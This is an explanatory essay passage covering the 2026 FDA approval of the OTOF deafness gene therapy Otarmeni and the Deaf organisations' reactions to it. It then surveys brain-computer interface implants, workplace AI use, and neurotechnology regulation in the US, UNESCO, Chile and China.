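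Between 2011 and 2013, sign language experts rated fifteen sign languages on UNESCO's scale for endangered languages and found none of them safe. They rated even those with strong official support, in Austria, Brazil, Denmark and New Zealand, as vulnerable. McKee, using a finer scale, rated New Zealand's sign language "threatened".

Official recognition has mostly helped people who already sign and hearing people who want to learn. Whether deaf children learn to sign depends more on what clinics tell parents in the first months and on whether other signing children live nearby, and recognition alone changes neither. The census figures McKee used end in 2013, before most of New Zealand's money for schools and families arrived, so they can't show whether a better-funded policy would have slowed the decline.

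## The gene therapy approved in 2026 and the return of the dispute

On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for deafness. It treats children and adults whose deafness is caused by faults in one gene, OTOF, a condition that affects about 50 babies born in the United States each year. A child with a cochlear implant is deaf whenever the device is off, but Otarmeni restores the ear's own hearing, so a child for whom it works fully is no longer deaf. Two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf, which had respected parents' choice of implants since 2000, publicly opposed using gene therapy to change people's hearing.

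### Repairing one protein

Inner hair cells in the cochlea turn sound into signals for the hearing nerve. They need a protein called otoferlin to release those signals, and a child with two faulty copies of its gene, OTOF, has no working otoferlin. The rest of the ear is usually intact, which made OTOF a much easier first target for gene therapy than the genes that more often cause deafness.

Otarmeni uses harmless viruses to carry a working copy of the gene into the ear. The gene is too long for one virus, so its makers split it between two, and both halves must join up in the same cell. Schott, Morgan and Schambach (2026), in *Sound effects*, explain that a genetic switch is meant to turn the gene on only in hair cells. According to *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) from the manufacturer, Regeneron, the surgeon operates under general anaesthetic and makes a small hole in one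 of the balance canals next to the cochlea. A pump then delivers about a quarter of a millilitre of fluid over 16 minutes. The route into the ear is much the same as for a cochlear implant.

Doctors may not use Otarmeni in an ear that already has a cochlear implant, but Schott and colleagues report that patients can still have an implant after gene therapy. Harlan Lane warned in 2002 that implants might rule out later treatments, as they now do for Otarmeni. Parents of a deaf baby now have a reason to find out the cause of the deafness before they choose an operation.

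Children with faulty OTOF may be diagnosed late. Many hospitals screen newborns by measuring faint echoes from the outer hair cells, which work normally in these children, so they can pass the test. Schott and colleagues suggest genetic screening of newborns. A baby who has passed a hearing test is also unlikely to have anybody signing to them, so a child diagnosed late misses out on language as well as sound.

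### What the trial showed

The evidence came from one trial, CHORD, which is still running. Liang (2026), who chaired the FDA's review committee, sets out the agency's reasoning in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*. Surgeons treated 24 children aged ten months to sixteen years, ten of them in one ear and fourteen in both. All were profoundly deaf, meaning they responded only to sounds above 90 decibels, if at all.

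The researchers defined success as a hearing threshold of 70 decibels or better after 24 weeks. Of the 20 children followed for that long, 16 met that standard. Nine could hear soft conversation, and three had normal hearing and could detect a whisper. Brainstem recordings, which do not depend on a child's cooperation, showed a response to sound in 14. A child with a threshold of 70 decibels still has considerable hearing loss, though doctors would not usually recommend an implant.

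In *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026), Regeneron announced a higher headline figure, with 42% of participants achieving normal hearing after longer follow-up. That is five of the twelve children whom researchers had followed for 48 weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *The FDA Approves the First-Ever Gene Therapy for Deafness* then gave the 42% as a share of everybody in the trial. The increase from three children to five may reflect real improvement, since hearing kept improving for two and a half years in a larger Chinese trial. In that trial, described in the review *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, 38 of 42 participants aged up to 32 recovered some hearing.

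CHORD had no control group, but this hardly matters for judging the hearing gains. Records of more than 200 people with the condition show that none of them improved without treatment, so practice cannot explain the children's gains, as critics could argue it did in the first implant trials. Side effects were mostly mild. Nine children had middle ear infections and six had dizziness or other balance problems, all of them temporary. In theory the viruses could cause cancer years later. Nobody in the trial has developed cancer, but half of the children had been followed for less than a year.

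The FDA based its approval on how well children heard tones, not on whether they had learned a language. Liang writes that it was unclear whether the hearing would last or lead to better speech. The FDA therefore granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. By August 2030, Regeneron must report on the speech, language and quality of life of at least 30 children two years after treatment. It must also follow at least 50 patients for ten years and report on their safety in 2040. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit does not appear.

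The Deaf critics of 1991 had asked for similar long-term studies. But the FDA wants Regeneron to compare treated children with untreated ones, and by 2030 most American children with this condition will presumably have had either the gene therapy or an implant. Parents are choosing between those two treatments, and the required study won't show which one gives a child better language.

### A fast approval and a free drug

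The FDA reviewed Otarmeni under a pilot scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which is meant to shorten reviews to one or two months from the usual ten to twelve. The FDA announced that it had approved the drug 61 days after filing, tying the record for this type of product. It counted from 21 February 2026, when it formally accepted the application. Regeneron had completed the application on 23 December and had been submitting parts of it since early November. Counted from those dates, the review took between four and six months.

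The FDA also approved the therapy for adults, though the trial had included none. It reasoned that the fault in the ear is the same at any age. As with implants, adults deaf from birth probably won't learn to understand much speech, but the agency thought hearing would still help them in daily life.

Regeneron gives the drug away in the United States as part of a wider deal on drug prices, according to Jensen (2026, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). Families may still have to pay for the operation (Myshko, 2026, *FDA approves the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss*). WMPL reported on 19 August that the first treatments outside a trial took place at Children's Wisconsin in Milwaukee (*Children's Wisconsin delivers first FDA-approved gene therapy for genetic hearing loss*, 2026). The hospital had treated two children and was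 one of only five centres in the country ready to give the therapy, according to WVBO-FM (*Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy*, 2026).

### The reactions

The argument began two years before the approval, in May 2024, when British newspapers celebrated a toddler who could hear after a gene therapy trial. Her parents called the result "mind-blowing" in CBS News' *Toddler born deaf can hear after gene therapy trial breakthrough*. The British Deaf Association replied that the medical profession was trying to eradicate the Deaf world "with no input from Deaf people" and demanded a full discussion before anyone approved such treatments for widespread use. The Limping Chicken, a Deaf news site, published the response in *BDA and Rose Ayling-Ellis respond to gene therapy 'cure'* (2024). Ayling-Ellis, a deaf actor, asked whether her generation would be the last deaf one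 and "end up in a museum somewhere".

The association's chief executive also made a more practical complaint. She said that British parents seldom hear about sign language when their child is diagnosed, and that the government does not pay for lessons. That complaint would be fair even if gene therapy did not exist, and a government could address it without taking a position on the therapy.

Families and doctors involved in the American trial were delighted. About three months after her son Travis was treated, Sierra Smith laughed out loud while driving and woke him, which had never happened before. Eliot Shearer, a Boston surgeon who helped run the trial, said he had seen a patient respond to their mother's voice and dance to music. Janet DesGeorges, who directs the parents' organisation Hands & Voices, was more neutral. In a comment that Regeneron included in its announcement, she listed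 sign language alongside speech and technology as ways of communicating, and said families deserved "balanced information and a range of options".

On 24 April, the day after the approval, Gallaudet University published a response from its Gene Editing Think Tank, a group of nine staff set up earlier that year. "We knew this moment was coming," they wrote. "That does not make it easier." They said that Deaf communities "are not problems waiting to be solved". They accepted that some Deaf people and families might see the therapy as a meaningful option while others would feel grief or resistance, and called all of these responses legitimate. Their one firm demand was that people decide with full information and without coercion.

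The public celebrations were much less careful. Stabile's *First-ever gene therapy for hearing loss gets FDA approval* (2026) appeared on the Fox News site with a video of President Trump showing off a formerly deaf two-year-old. The video's title included the words "miracle cure".

### The association's third position

The National Association of the Deaf published its principles, *Standing Our Ground* (2026), on 7 May. The association accepts that gene therapy may have a place in serious and life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity". It regards deafness as a form of human diversity and wants governments and charities to fund access, education and jobs instead of "the biological removal of a linguistic minority".

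These principles revive the cultural argument that the association made in 1991 and dropped in 2000. But the association does not ask the FDA to withdraw its approval or hospitals to refuse to operate, as it once did with implants. It doesn't dispute that the treatment works, and it doesn't mention Otarmeni by name. It still calls informed choice "essential", but argues that parents who have only heard from doctors are not really making an informed choice.

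It is hard to say what the association wants a particular family to do, because it opposes the use of the therapy but also supports an informed choice, which must include the choice to use it. Its 2000 position was clearer because it accepted the parents' decision and listed what a clinic owed the child afterwards. The new principles contain no comparable guidance for treated children, such as whether their families should sign with them while waiting to see how well they hear. This gap matters in practice because four of the first 20 children had not reached even the 70-decibel mark after 24 weeks.

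The association links the therapy to the Milan congress of 1880 and to eugenics, and both comparisons are somewhat strained. It presents its founding that year as a response to the congress, but its first convention met in Cincinnati in August, a few weeks before the delegates in Milan voted. It also warns of a "chilling resonance" with eugenics. Eugenicists tried to stop deaf people from having deaf children, whereas Otarmeni acts in the ear of a living child, who still carries the faulty genes and can pass them on. Choosing embryos to avoid deafness would be much closer to eugenics. The association might answer that it is comparing attitudes, not methods. The historian Jaipreet Virdi made a similar point when she told NPR that such therapies reinforce the idea that deafness is a problem to fix.

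### Who had a say

One of the association's main demands is that Deaf leaders, scholars and ethicists be included in every phase of research and policy. The FDA's process in 2026 was, if anything, more closed than the one the association complained about in 1991.

| | Implants for children, 1990 | Otarmeni, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children in the evidence | 200 | 24 |
| Time from complete application to approval | About 13 months | 4 months |
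| Outside advice | Panel of ear, nose and throat specialists; also scientists, manufacturers and parents | No advisory committee; the listed reviewers and consultants all work for the FDA |
| Deaf organisations | None consulted | No sign of any consultation |
| Language | Hardly studied | Not part of the case for approval; results due by 2030 |

Liang explains that the FDA skipped the advisory committee because the trial had raised no "unresolved scientific or regulatory questions" that such a meeting could help with. This is reasonable as far as hearing goes, because nobody seriously doubted the result. But advisory committees normally meet in public and set aside time for anybody who wants to speak, so the FDA also gave up the usual occasion for Deaf organisations to address it. In June it held a public meeting on which drugs should qualify for the voucher scheme and how the review should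 work. That was six weeks too late for Otarmeni, and a general meeting on drug reviews was not a suitable place to discuss deafness.

The specialists did no better. *International expert consensus on gene therapy for hereditary hearing loss* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first international guidelines, drawn up between March 2024 and March 2025. Forty-six experts in ear surgery, genetics, audiology, gene therapy and hearing rehabilitation voted in three rounds and kept only the statements that at least 75% of them supported. The list of fields does not include Deaf studies, sign language or any patients' group. Of the 30 agreed statements, 21 are about choosing and examining patients, one is about ethical review and one is about rehabilitation, by which the experts mean training in listening and speech. Fan and colleagues call this a "globally endorsed framework", which is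 a large claim for 46 people from a few professions. Some of the experts may be deaf, but nobody was there to represent signing families.

Deaf involvement in the trial is harder to judge. Regeneron's announcement quotes a surgeon, a company scientist and a parents' organisation, and mentions no Deaf adviser, though the company may have had Deaf advisers in private. Suitable people were easy to find, since Gallaudet had held three internal sessions on gene editing in the two years before the approval, and its think tank includes a biologist, a philosopher and a historian. Deaf people did discuss the subject seriously, but without the regulator or the manufacturer.

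Consultation could have changed the conditions of the FDA's approval, though probably not the decision itself. A scholar of sign language would surely have asked why the follow-up study leaves out children with implants, and whether children who sign will get any credit on the language tests.

However, the association asks for more than consultation. It writes that any advance made without the "leadership" of the affected community is an act of exclusion. Most children with faulty OTOF have hearing parents, who are affected at least as directly and whom the association does not represent. Regulators could reasonably give Deaf organisations a say in decisions without letting them lead.

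### Why the conflict came back

The simplest explanation is that gene therapy threatens the signing community in a way implants did not. A child with an implant is still deaf and may grow up signing, but a child who can hear a whisper without a device is not deaf. Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a Gallaudet philosopher who now sits on the think tank, said in 2024 that a signing community needs "a critical mass of people" to survive.

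Otarmeni alone won't noticeably reduce the number of new signers. Suppose 38 of every 100 deaf children would grow up signing if clinics left the matter to families, as in the Australian example. If all 50 American babies born with the condition each year got the therapy and none of them learned to sign, the country would lose about 19 new signers a year. The alarm is about the genetic treatments that could follow. Three leading researchers, Wang, Moser and Petit (2026), in *OTOF Gene Therapy*, call the gene a "pathfinder" for genetic cures of hereditary deafness in general. Deaf organisations see the approval the same way.

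The small numbers also made opposition less risky for the association. Condemning implants would have driven away thousands of families by 2000, but in 2026 the association risked offending perhaps fifty a year. This is an inference from timing, since the association has not explained its reasoning, but it would also explain why Gallaudet, which has to recruit students whatever their hearing, took a softer line.

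Some of the old grievances had never gone away. There is no sign that clinics ever agreed to the association's 2000 conditions, and when gene therapy arrived, doctors, companies and regulators again settled the terms among themselves. The Dutch organisations that helped write their own conditions in 2001 would have had less reason for grievance, though it isn't clear how they have responded to gene therapy.

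Another fear is that families who refuse the therapy will lose accommodations. The article *Beyond the traditional distinctions of genome editing* cites an argument that if deafness became correctable, parents who refused the correction would lose any moral claim on others to pay for costly accommodations. A free drug makes that argument more tempting, because parents can no longer say they couldn't afford it. But it is a bad argument, because withdrawing an interpreter would punish the child, who refused nothing, and because most of the children treated so far still have some hearing loss and may need help at school anyway.

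The conflict seems to have returned only in part. Official positions have hardened, at least in the United States and Britain, but nobody seems to have gone to court over Otarmeni, and there are no reports of pickets at the five treatment centres or of families being called butchers. The association announced a task force and promised collaboration as well as advocacy. So far the dispute has been carried on through statements, though with so few families involved, it has had little opportunity to get worse.

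### GJB2

A treatment for GJB2 deafness would be a much harder test. Faults in this gene cause about half of all deafness that has no other symptoms and is inherited through a faulty copy from each parent. On 31 August 2026 the French medicines agency allowed Sensorion to begin a trial of a gene therapy for it, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026). The first patient should receive the therapy by early 2027. The researchers will test the safety of two doses in one ear before they treat both ears. Sensorion is also seeking permission in Canada, Australia and the United States.

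In June, after Regeneron won approval for Otarmeni and began giving it away, Sensorion dropped the rival therapy it had been testing and made GJB2 its main gene therapy programme. The free supply that gave poorer families access to Otarmeni thus also pushed a competitor towards the gene that matters most to the future of signing communities.

Gene therapy for GJB2 deafness is far from certain to work. In OTOF deafness the cells survive and lack one protein, whereas faults in GJB2 can make cells in the cochlea degenerate, so treatment may come too late. The review *Exploring Embryonic and Postnatal Gene Therapy Approaches for GJB2-Related Deafness* covers treatment before and after birth and concludes that serious scientific, technical and ethical barriers remain. If treatment worked only very early, parents could not wait until the child was able to decide. With OTOF, waiting is at least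 partly possible because the ear stays treatable into adulthood, although the brain's readiness to learn speech does not last that long.

The arguments over such a therapy would again be about infants. Faults in GJB2 also seem to cause some severe hearing loss in older adults, but these patients mostly want their hearing back, and few Deaf people object to treating them. The two lead investigators whom The Hearing Review names are ear surgeons, and one of them runs a cochlear implant programme. But the trial has not treated anybody yet, so Sensorion and the regulators could still ask Deaf organisations which outcomes it should measure and what parents should be told before they enrol a child.

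## Brain implants and AI tools: devices, users and rules so far

Implanted brain-computer interfaces are at an earlier stage than cochlear implants were in 1990. By December 2026 China had approved one for sale to paralysed patients. The FDA had approved none of the comparable American devices, so people in the United States could get one only by joining a trial. Companies and universities have implanted devices in dozens of people, nearly all of whom are paralysed or can't speak clearly, whereas tens of millions of people already use AI tools at work. Most of today's cognitive augmentation therefore comes from software, but most of the rules written with the brain in mind deal with implants and headsets.

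### How neural activity becomes words

Casey Harrell, an American in his late forties, has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He can hardly use his hands, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 he joined BrainGate2, a university trial, and a surgeon placed four arrays, each with 64 tiny electrodes, in the part of his brain that controls speech. Wires connect the arrays to a computer through sockets on his head.

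When Harrell tries to say a word, the brain cells that would have moved his lips and tongue still fire. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) describes the usual way of turning such activity into text. A neural network first estimates which phonemes, or basic speech sounds, the person is attempting. A language model, software that has learned which words tend to occur together, then finds the most likely sentence. If the network's estimates fit both "coat" and "goat" after "she put on her", the language model selects "coat". A speech synthesiser then reads the sentence aloud in a voice like the one he used to have.

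For the simpler task of moving a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his right hand, and two further decoders turn the resulting brain activity into cursor movements and clicks, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He turns on cursor control by looking at a button on the screen.

Researchers score speech decoders by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the intended sentence

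The error rate has fallen quickly. According to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an earlier system with a 125,000-word vocabulary got about one word in four wrong. Harrell's got one in forty wrong over its first eight months, and now gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong in controlled tests. The two systems used different electrodes in different people, so better software explains only part of the gain.

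Two experiments give an idea of how much the language model contributes. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) decoded recordings from a person with ALS. Without an external language model, the decoder got 23.8% of the letters and other characters wrong, often because it misplaced the gaps between words. In a Chinese study, *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a simple language model raised the share of correct characters from 61.5% to 73.1% in a single day's session, but the margins of error overlap.

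A larger model doesn't necessarily decode speech better. The system in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* used a compact decoder and a lightweight language model, and got 1.62% of words wrong on a standard set of recordings. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that the strongest gains in a 2024 comparison of decoders came from combining several decoders and using a language model to choose among their candidate sentences.

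The drawback is that a language model's mistakes look like ordinary sentences. When the neural signal is weak, the model fills the gap with what people usually say, which may not be what the user meant. Harrell can see the text and judge it, and he rated 92% of his sentences at home as accurate or mostly correct. That roughly agrees with the 99% word accuracy measured in the laboratory. His sentences averaged about eleven words, so if errors fall at random, about 90% of sentences should contain no error (0.99^11).

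Some systems go further and let AI write the words. In 2024 Synchron, an American company, added an OpenAI model that suggests replies, so a user can pick one instead of spelling it out. This saves a paralysed person a great deal of effort, and chatbots offer healthy office workers much the same service. A device meant to restore lost abilities can therefore include augmentation that nobody planned.

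Researchers are also trying to turn brain signals directly into speech, without producing text first. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes a system that does this within ten milliseconds and keeps some of the speaker's intonation. Nobody has yet shown that it works over years of daily use.

### Who has an implant

| Company | Where the electrodes sit | People with an implant | Main purpose | Status in December 2026 |
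| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuralink (US) | Fine threads in the brain's movement area | More than 30 | Controlling computers and robot arms; speech | Cleared to start a pivotal trial |
| Synchron (US, founded in Australia) | Inside a vein next to the movement area | 10 with the first-generation device | Controlling computers | Enrolment for the second-generation device paused |
| Paradromics (US) | In the brain, recording single cells | At least one | Speech | Early trial, recruiting across the US |
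| Neuracle (China) | On the membrane that covers the brain | Trial patients, and paying ones since July 2026 | Hand movement | Approved for sale |
| NeuroXess (China) | Under the same membrane | Still in trials | Hand movement | Accepted for fast-track review |

Of the American companies, Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has implanted devices in the most people. The FDA rejected its first application for human trials in 2022 over safety concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio USA. Some of the threads in the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, came loose after the operation in January 2024, and engineers changed the software to make better use of the rest. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports the second participant's result. Neuralink reports no serious adverse events caused by the device, but that count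 presumably leaves out electrodes that stop working.

The results have improved since. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), published by the enthusiasts' website Tesla North, reports that 21 people had the Neuralink implant by January. One of them controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10. These are Neuralink's own figures, but if they hold up, a paralysed man can already control a cursor slightly better than most people can with a mouse.

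In late November the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

Synchron's implant doesn't require opening the skull. A doctor threads a mesh tube carrying electrodes through the jugular vein in the neck until it rests in a vein beside the brain. The vein's wall weakens the signal, so the device picks up less than electrodes in the brain itself. A year after getting the first version, none of the ten recipients had died or suffered lasting extra disability because of the device. One has used it for more than five years. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial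 for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing its own pivotal trial for this year. On 12 November, Synchron paused enrolling patients for its second version because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that the FDA had not ordered the pause and that nobody had found a safety problem. Synchron, which had raised $345 million, also laid off staff.

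Paradromics implanted its first long-term participant, a Michigan woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, in June. By September she could talk to her grandchildren on the phone through the implant. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." Paradromics (2026) also found distinct brain patterns for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined. That could spare users a lot of effort, but also makes it more important to know which thoughts a device picks up.

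Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that Chinese regulators registered Neuracle's NEO system on 13 March 2026. On 13 July a surgeon in Shanghai implanted it in a man who had lost much of the use of his hands in a car accident ten years earlier. It works through external equipment that moves the hand. Chinese media, including China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), called this the first commercial implant of its kind. That depends on what counts as a brain-computer interface (BCI), since doctors already treated epilepsy with implants that record brain activity and respond with electrical pulses.

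Implants are also starting to combine uses. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulates his brain to help him recover movement and also lets him control a computer.

Evidence on the safety of implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) is limited. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews it and finds small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study, and incomplete long-term monitoring. Tu concludes that no type of implanted BCI should yet be treated as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it would be much harder to justify for someone who only wants a better memory.

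### Who says they want augmentation

Paradromics is the most open about pursuing augmentation. It describes its purpose as moving from "restoring human function to advancing human possibility", and imagines implants that extend human intelligence through AI. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, calls the device a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects users to query and control AI models with it soon.

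Neuralink's trials are all for people with disabilities, but Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the device has proved safe. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, connects Neuralink with Silicon Valley's idea of fusing human and artificial intelligence. Synchron has announced a plan for what it calls a "cognitive" AI model, trained on recordings of brain activity, but the uses Synchron has demonstrated are for paralysed people. One wore a headset and controlled the lights, music, a robot vacuum cleaner and a pet feeder at home.

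None of these companies has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better. Their statements about augmentation help to attract investors, so they are weak evidence of what anybody will build. The statements still matter for the public argument, because critics can quote them as evidence that the companies' aims go beyond treatment, whereas cochlear implant surgeons could honestly say that they wanted only to treat deafness.

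### What users report

Harrell used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). At his average of 56 words a minute, he would have needed about 600 hours to produce his almost two million words, so for most of that time he was reading, listening, thinking or using the cursor. He works part-time as a consultant. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with Card, one of the researchers, Harrell explains that he can now read to his seven-year-old daughter, who can't remember him speaking naturally.

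One implant user with ALS says he agreed to brain surgery because "when you have ALS, you have a different calculation of risk." Every morning his wife cleans the skin around the sockets and plugs him in, and calibration takes about five minutes. He would like a portable, wireless system that goes straight from brain to voice and doesn't leave users with "pedestals sticking out of their head."

Arbaugh told Vance he had felt that he only used resources and gave nothing back. He wanted to play video games again, and he liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. On Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, he says the implant helped him find work. Neuralink chose that quotation, but his account to Vance is similar.

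Not every user is pleased. An article in AANS Neurosurgeon, a magazine for American neurosurgeons, describes a NeuroVista implant that warned 15 people with epilepsy how likely a seizure was. A researcher later interviewed six of them. Four felt more in control, and one said that "with this device I found myself." But another woman, who had never thought of herself as an epileptic, said the implant made her feel "like I was just sick all the time", and she became depressed. She is only one person, but her complaint resembles the objection of Deaf people who did not see themselves as patients before cochlear implants were offered as a treatment.

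The same article treats cochlear implants as a reassuring precedent, saying that patients' interests prevailed and "the viability of the communities was preserved." That is too positive, because signing communities have shrunk in New Zealand and Iceland. Neurosurgeons who think the dispute ended well for everyone are likely to underestimate the next dispute.

Users influence design mainly as testers. Harrell calls himself a "super user" with lots of feedback to give, and his co-author Nicholas Card says the field is already heading towards the three changes Harrell wants. Tu wants participants and carers to help shape safety checks before regulators adopt them. Users also advise researchers and companies through the BCI Pioneers Coalition, which Ian Burkhart, a paralysed American who took part in an earlier trial, helped set up. These arrangements involve people who chose an implant, while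 people with paralysis who considered one and said no have had much less of a say. There is no BCI counterpart to the National Association of the Deaf.

### When the maker stops: Argus II

The Argus II was an implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and patches of light, which let some of them find a doorway or follow a kerb. The FDA approved it in 2013 under a scheme for rare conditions that requires evidence of safety and probable benefit, but not full proof that a device works.

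About 350 people worldwide received Second Sight's retinal implant. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users had been left without repairs or spare parts. One user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan for a suspected tumour but could not find out from the company whether an MRI, which uses powerful magnets, was safe with his implant. Barbara Campbell's implant had stopped working while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and it stayed in her eye because removing it would have required more surgery.

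The company later merged with another firm. The users had consented to the risks of surgery, but hardly anybody had asked them to consider what would happen if the company failed.

When NeuroVista ran out of money, its users had to choose between having their implants removed and keeping devices that nobody maintained. Rita Leggett, who felt that the device had become part of her, tried to keep hers, but it was removed against her wishes.

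Abandonment is a particular danger for brain implants because the makers are young companies with few patients. Synchron's pause and layoffs show how quickly a well-funded company's plans can change, though they do not mean that it will abandon its ten users. Tu proposes a safety framework that includes a stage for the end of a device's use, and counts the loss of functions people depend on as a harm. Requiring companies to set aside money for support, replacement or removal before they implant anyone would be a stronger protection. None of the rules described below clearly requires this.

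### AI tools at work

Gallup's November 2026 report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In December, *Fortune* reported US Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of businesses used AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because employees can use AI without their employer adopting it and large firms employ many people.

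These surveys measure use, not whether people think better. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy an email has hardly augmented their reasoning. At the other extreme, OpenAI reported in November on its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. It estimated that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A researcher with such agents gets far more done, but the AI does much of the thinking, and the researcher may think no better without it. This still counts as augmentation by the definition used here, because the person can do more with the technology than without it.

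Much of the adoption of AI tools also happens without a decision comparable to a parent's consent to surgery, as when an employer buys a licence or a word processor gains a new button. By Gallup's figures, up to 47% of employees don't use AI at work even a few times a year, but the figures don't show how many have refused it and how many have no use for it.

### The FDA

The FDA treats implanted BCIs as medical devices, as it did cochlear implants in 1990. A company needs permission before it can test its device on people. It then usually runs a small feasibility study and a pivotal trial before applying for approval. MedTech Dive reports that Synchron was the first company to get permission to test a permanently implanted BCI. The FDA's 2021 guidance for companies covers BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation.

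US law defines a medical device broadly enough to include anything intended to affect the structure or function of the body, so a company selling a memory implant to healthy people would also need approval. But the FDA has to weigh benefits against risks for a stated use, and its BCI guidance does not address how much surgical risk is acceptable for a better memory.

Augmentation could also arrive without that decision. Once the FDA has approved a device for one use, doctors may generally use it for others, though the company may not advertise those uses. A surgeon could in principle implant an approved speech device in a healthy person. The agency also mostly leaves alone low-risk headsets marketed as improving concentration or sleep.

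These rules do not prevent a company from seeking approval for children later, as cochlear implant makers did. The consent rules protect people who refuse to join a trial, but not people who decline an approved implant and then lose a job to someone who has one.

### UNESCO

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers medical and consumer devices that read or influence the nervous system, so it applies to augmentation. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require free and informed consent.

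UNESCO's guidance on children is the clearest of the rules described here. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for anything other than treatment, because their brains are still developing. This would rule out augmenting a healthy child, but not an implant like the cochlear implant, which doctors regard as treatment. People would therefore have to decide again what counts as treatment, which was the hardest question in the case of deaf children. UNESCO also warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity, and wants explicit consent from workers.

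A UNESCO recommendation is not binding, and governments decide how to put it into effect. The United States, where most of the companies discussed here are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

### Chile

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to say that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The law must especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The amendment applies whatever the purpose of a device.

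Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional amendment protecting brain data in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset records brain activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored his data on its servers, and he could not get full access to his recordings without paying for a licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the Chilean authorities to examine whether the product met the country's rules.

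The ruling was a success for a right that could easily have gone unenforced. But the case concerned data from a cheap consumer device that the buyer could have taken off. The amendment has no specific rule on augmenting children, and the court did not have to decide whether an employer or school may favour people who use such devices.

### US state laws on neural data

Colorado and California passed the first US laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Each state added brain or nerve data to an existing privacy law. The laws regulate how companies handle this data, whether the customer wants to treat an illness or concentrate better, so they affect augmentation only indirectly.

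Colorado generally requires a company to get consent before processing neural data, but its law covers the data only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. California lets consumers limit how a business uses their neural data. Connecticut's law covers data from the brain and spinal cord, while California's also covers data from nerves in the rest of the body.

California's definition of neural data excludes information that a company infers from something other than neural activity. A headset's record of a worker's attention could therefore count as neural data, but an AI tool's guess about that attention based on the worker's typing would not. Such guesses are currently a much more common way to learn how somebody thinks than headset recordings.

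These laws let people refuse some uses of their data, but they don't cover whether a child may use a device or whether an employer may require one.

### China

China regulates BCIs mostly as medical products and is encouraging the industry to grow. In June 2026 its medical products agency published principles for classifying and naming BCI devices, including invasive and implanted ones. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that NeuroXess entered a special review programme for innovative devices in July.

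In September the agency approved a standard for BCI devices that use AI to process brain signals, which takes effect on 1 September 2027. *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard* (Du and Li, 2026) reports that it sets requirements for collecting, labelling, storing and giving access to the data. Good data should make decoders more reliable. The standard does not cover who should have an implant.

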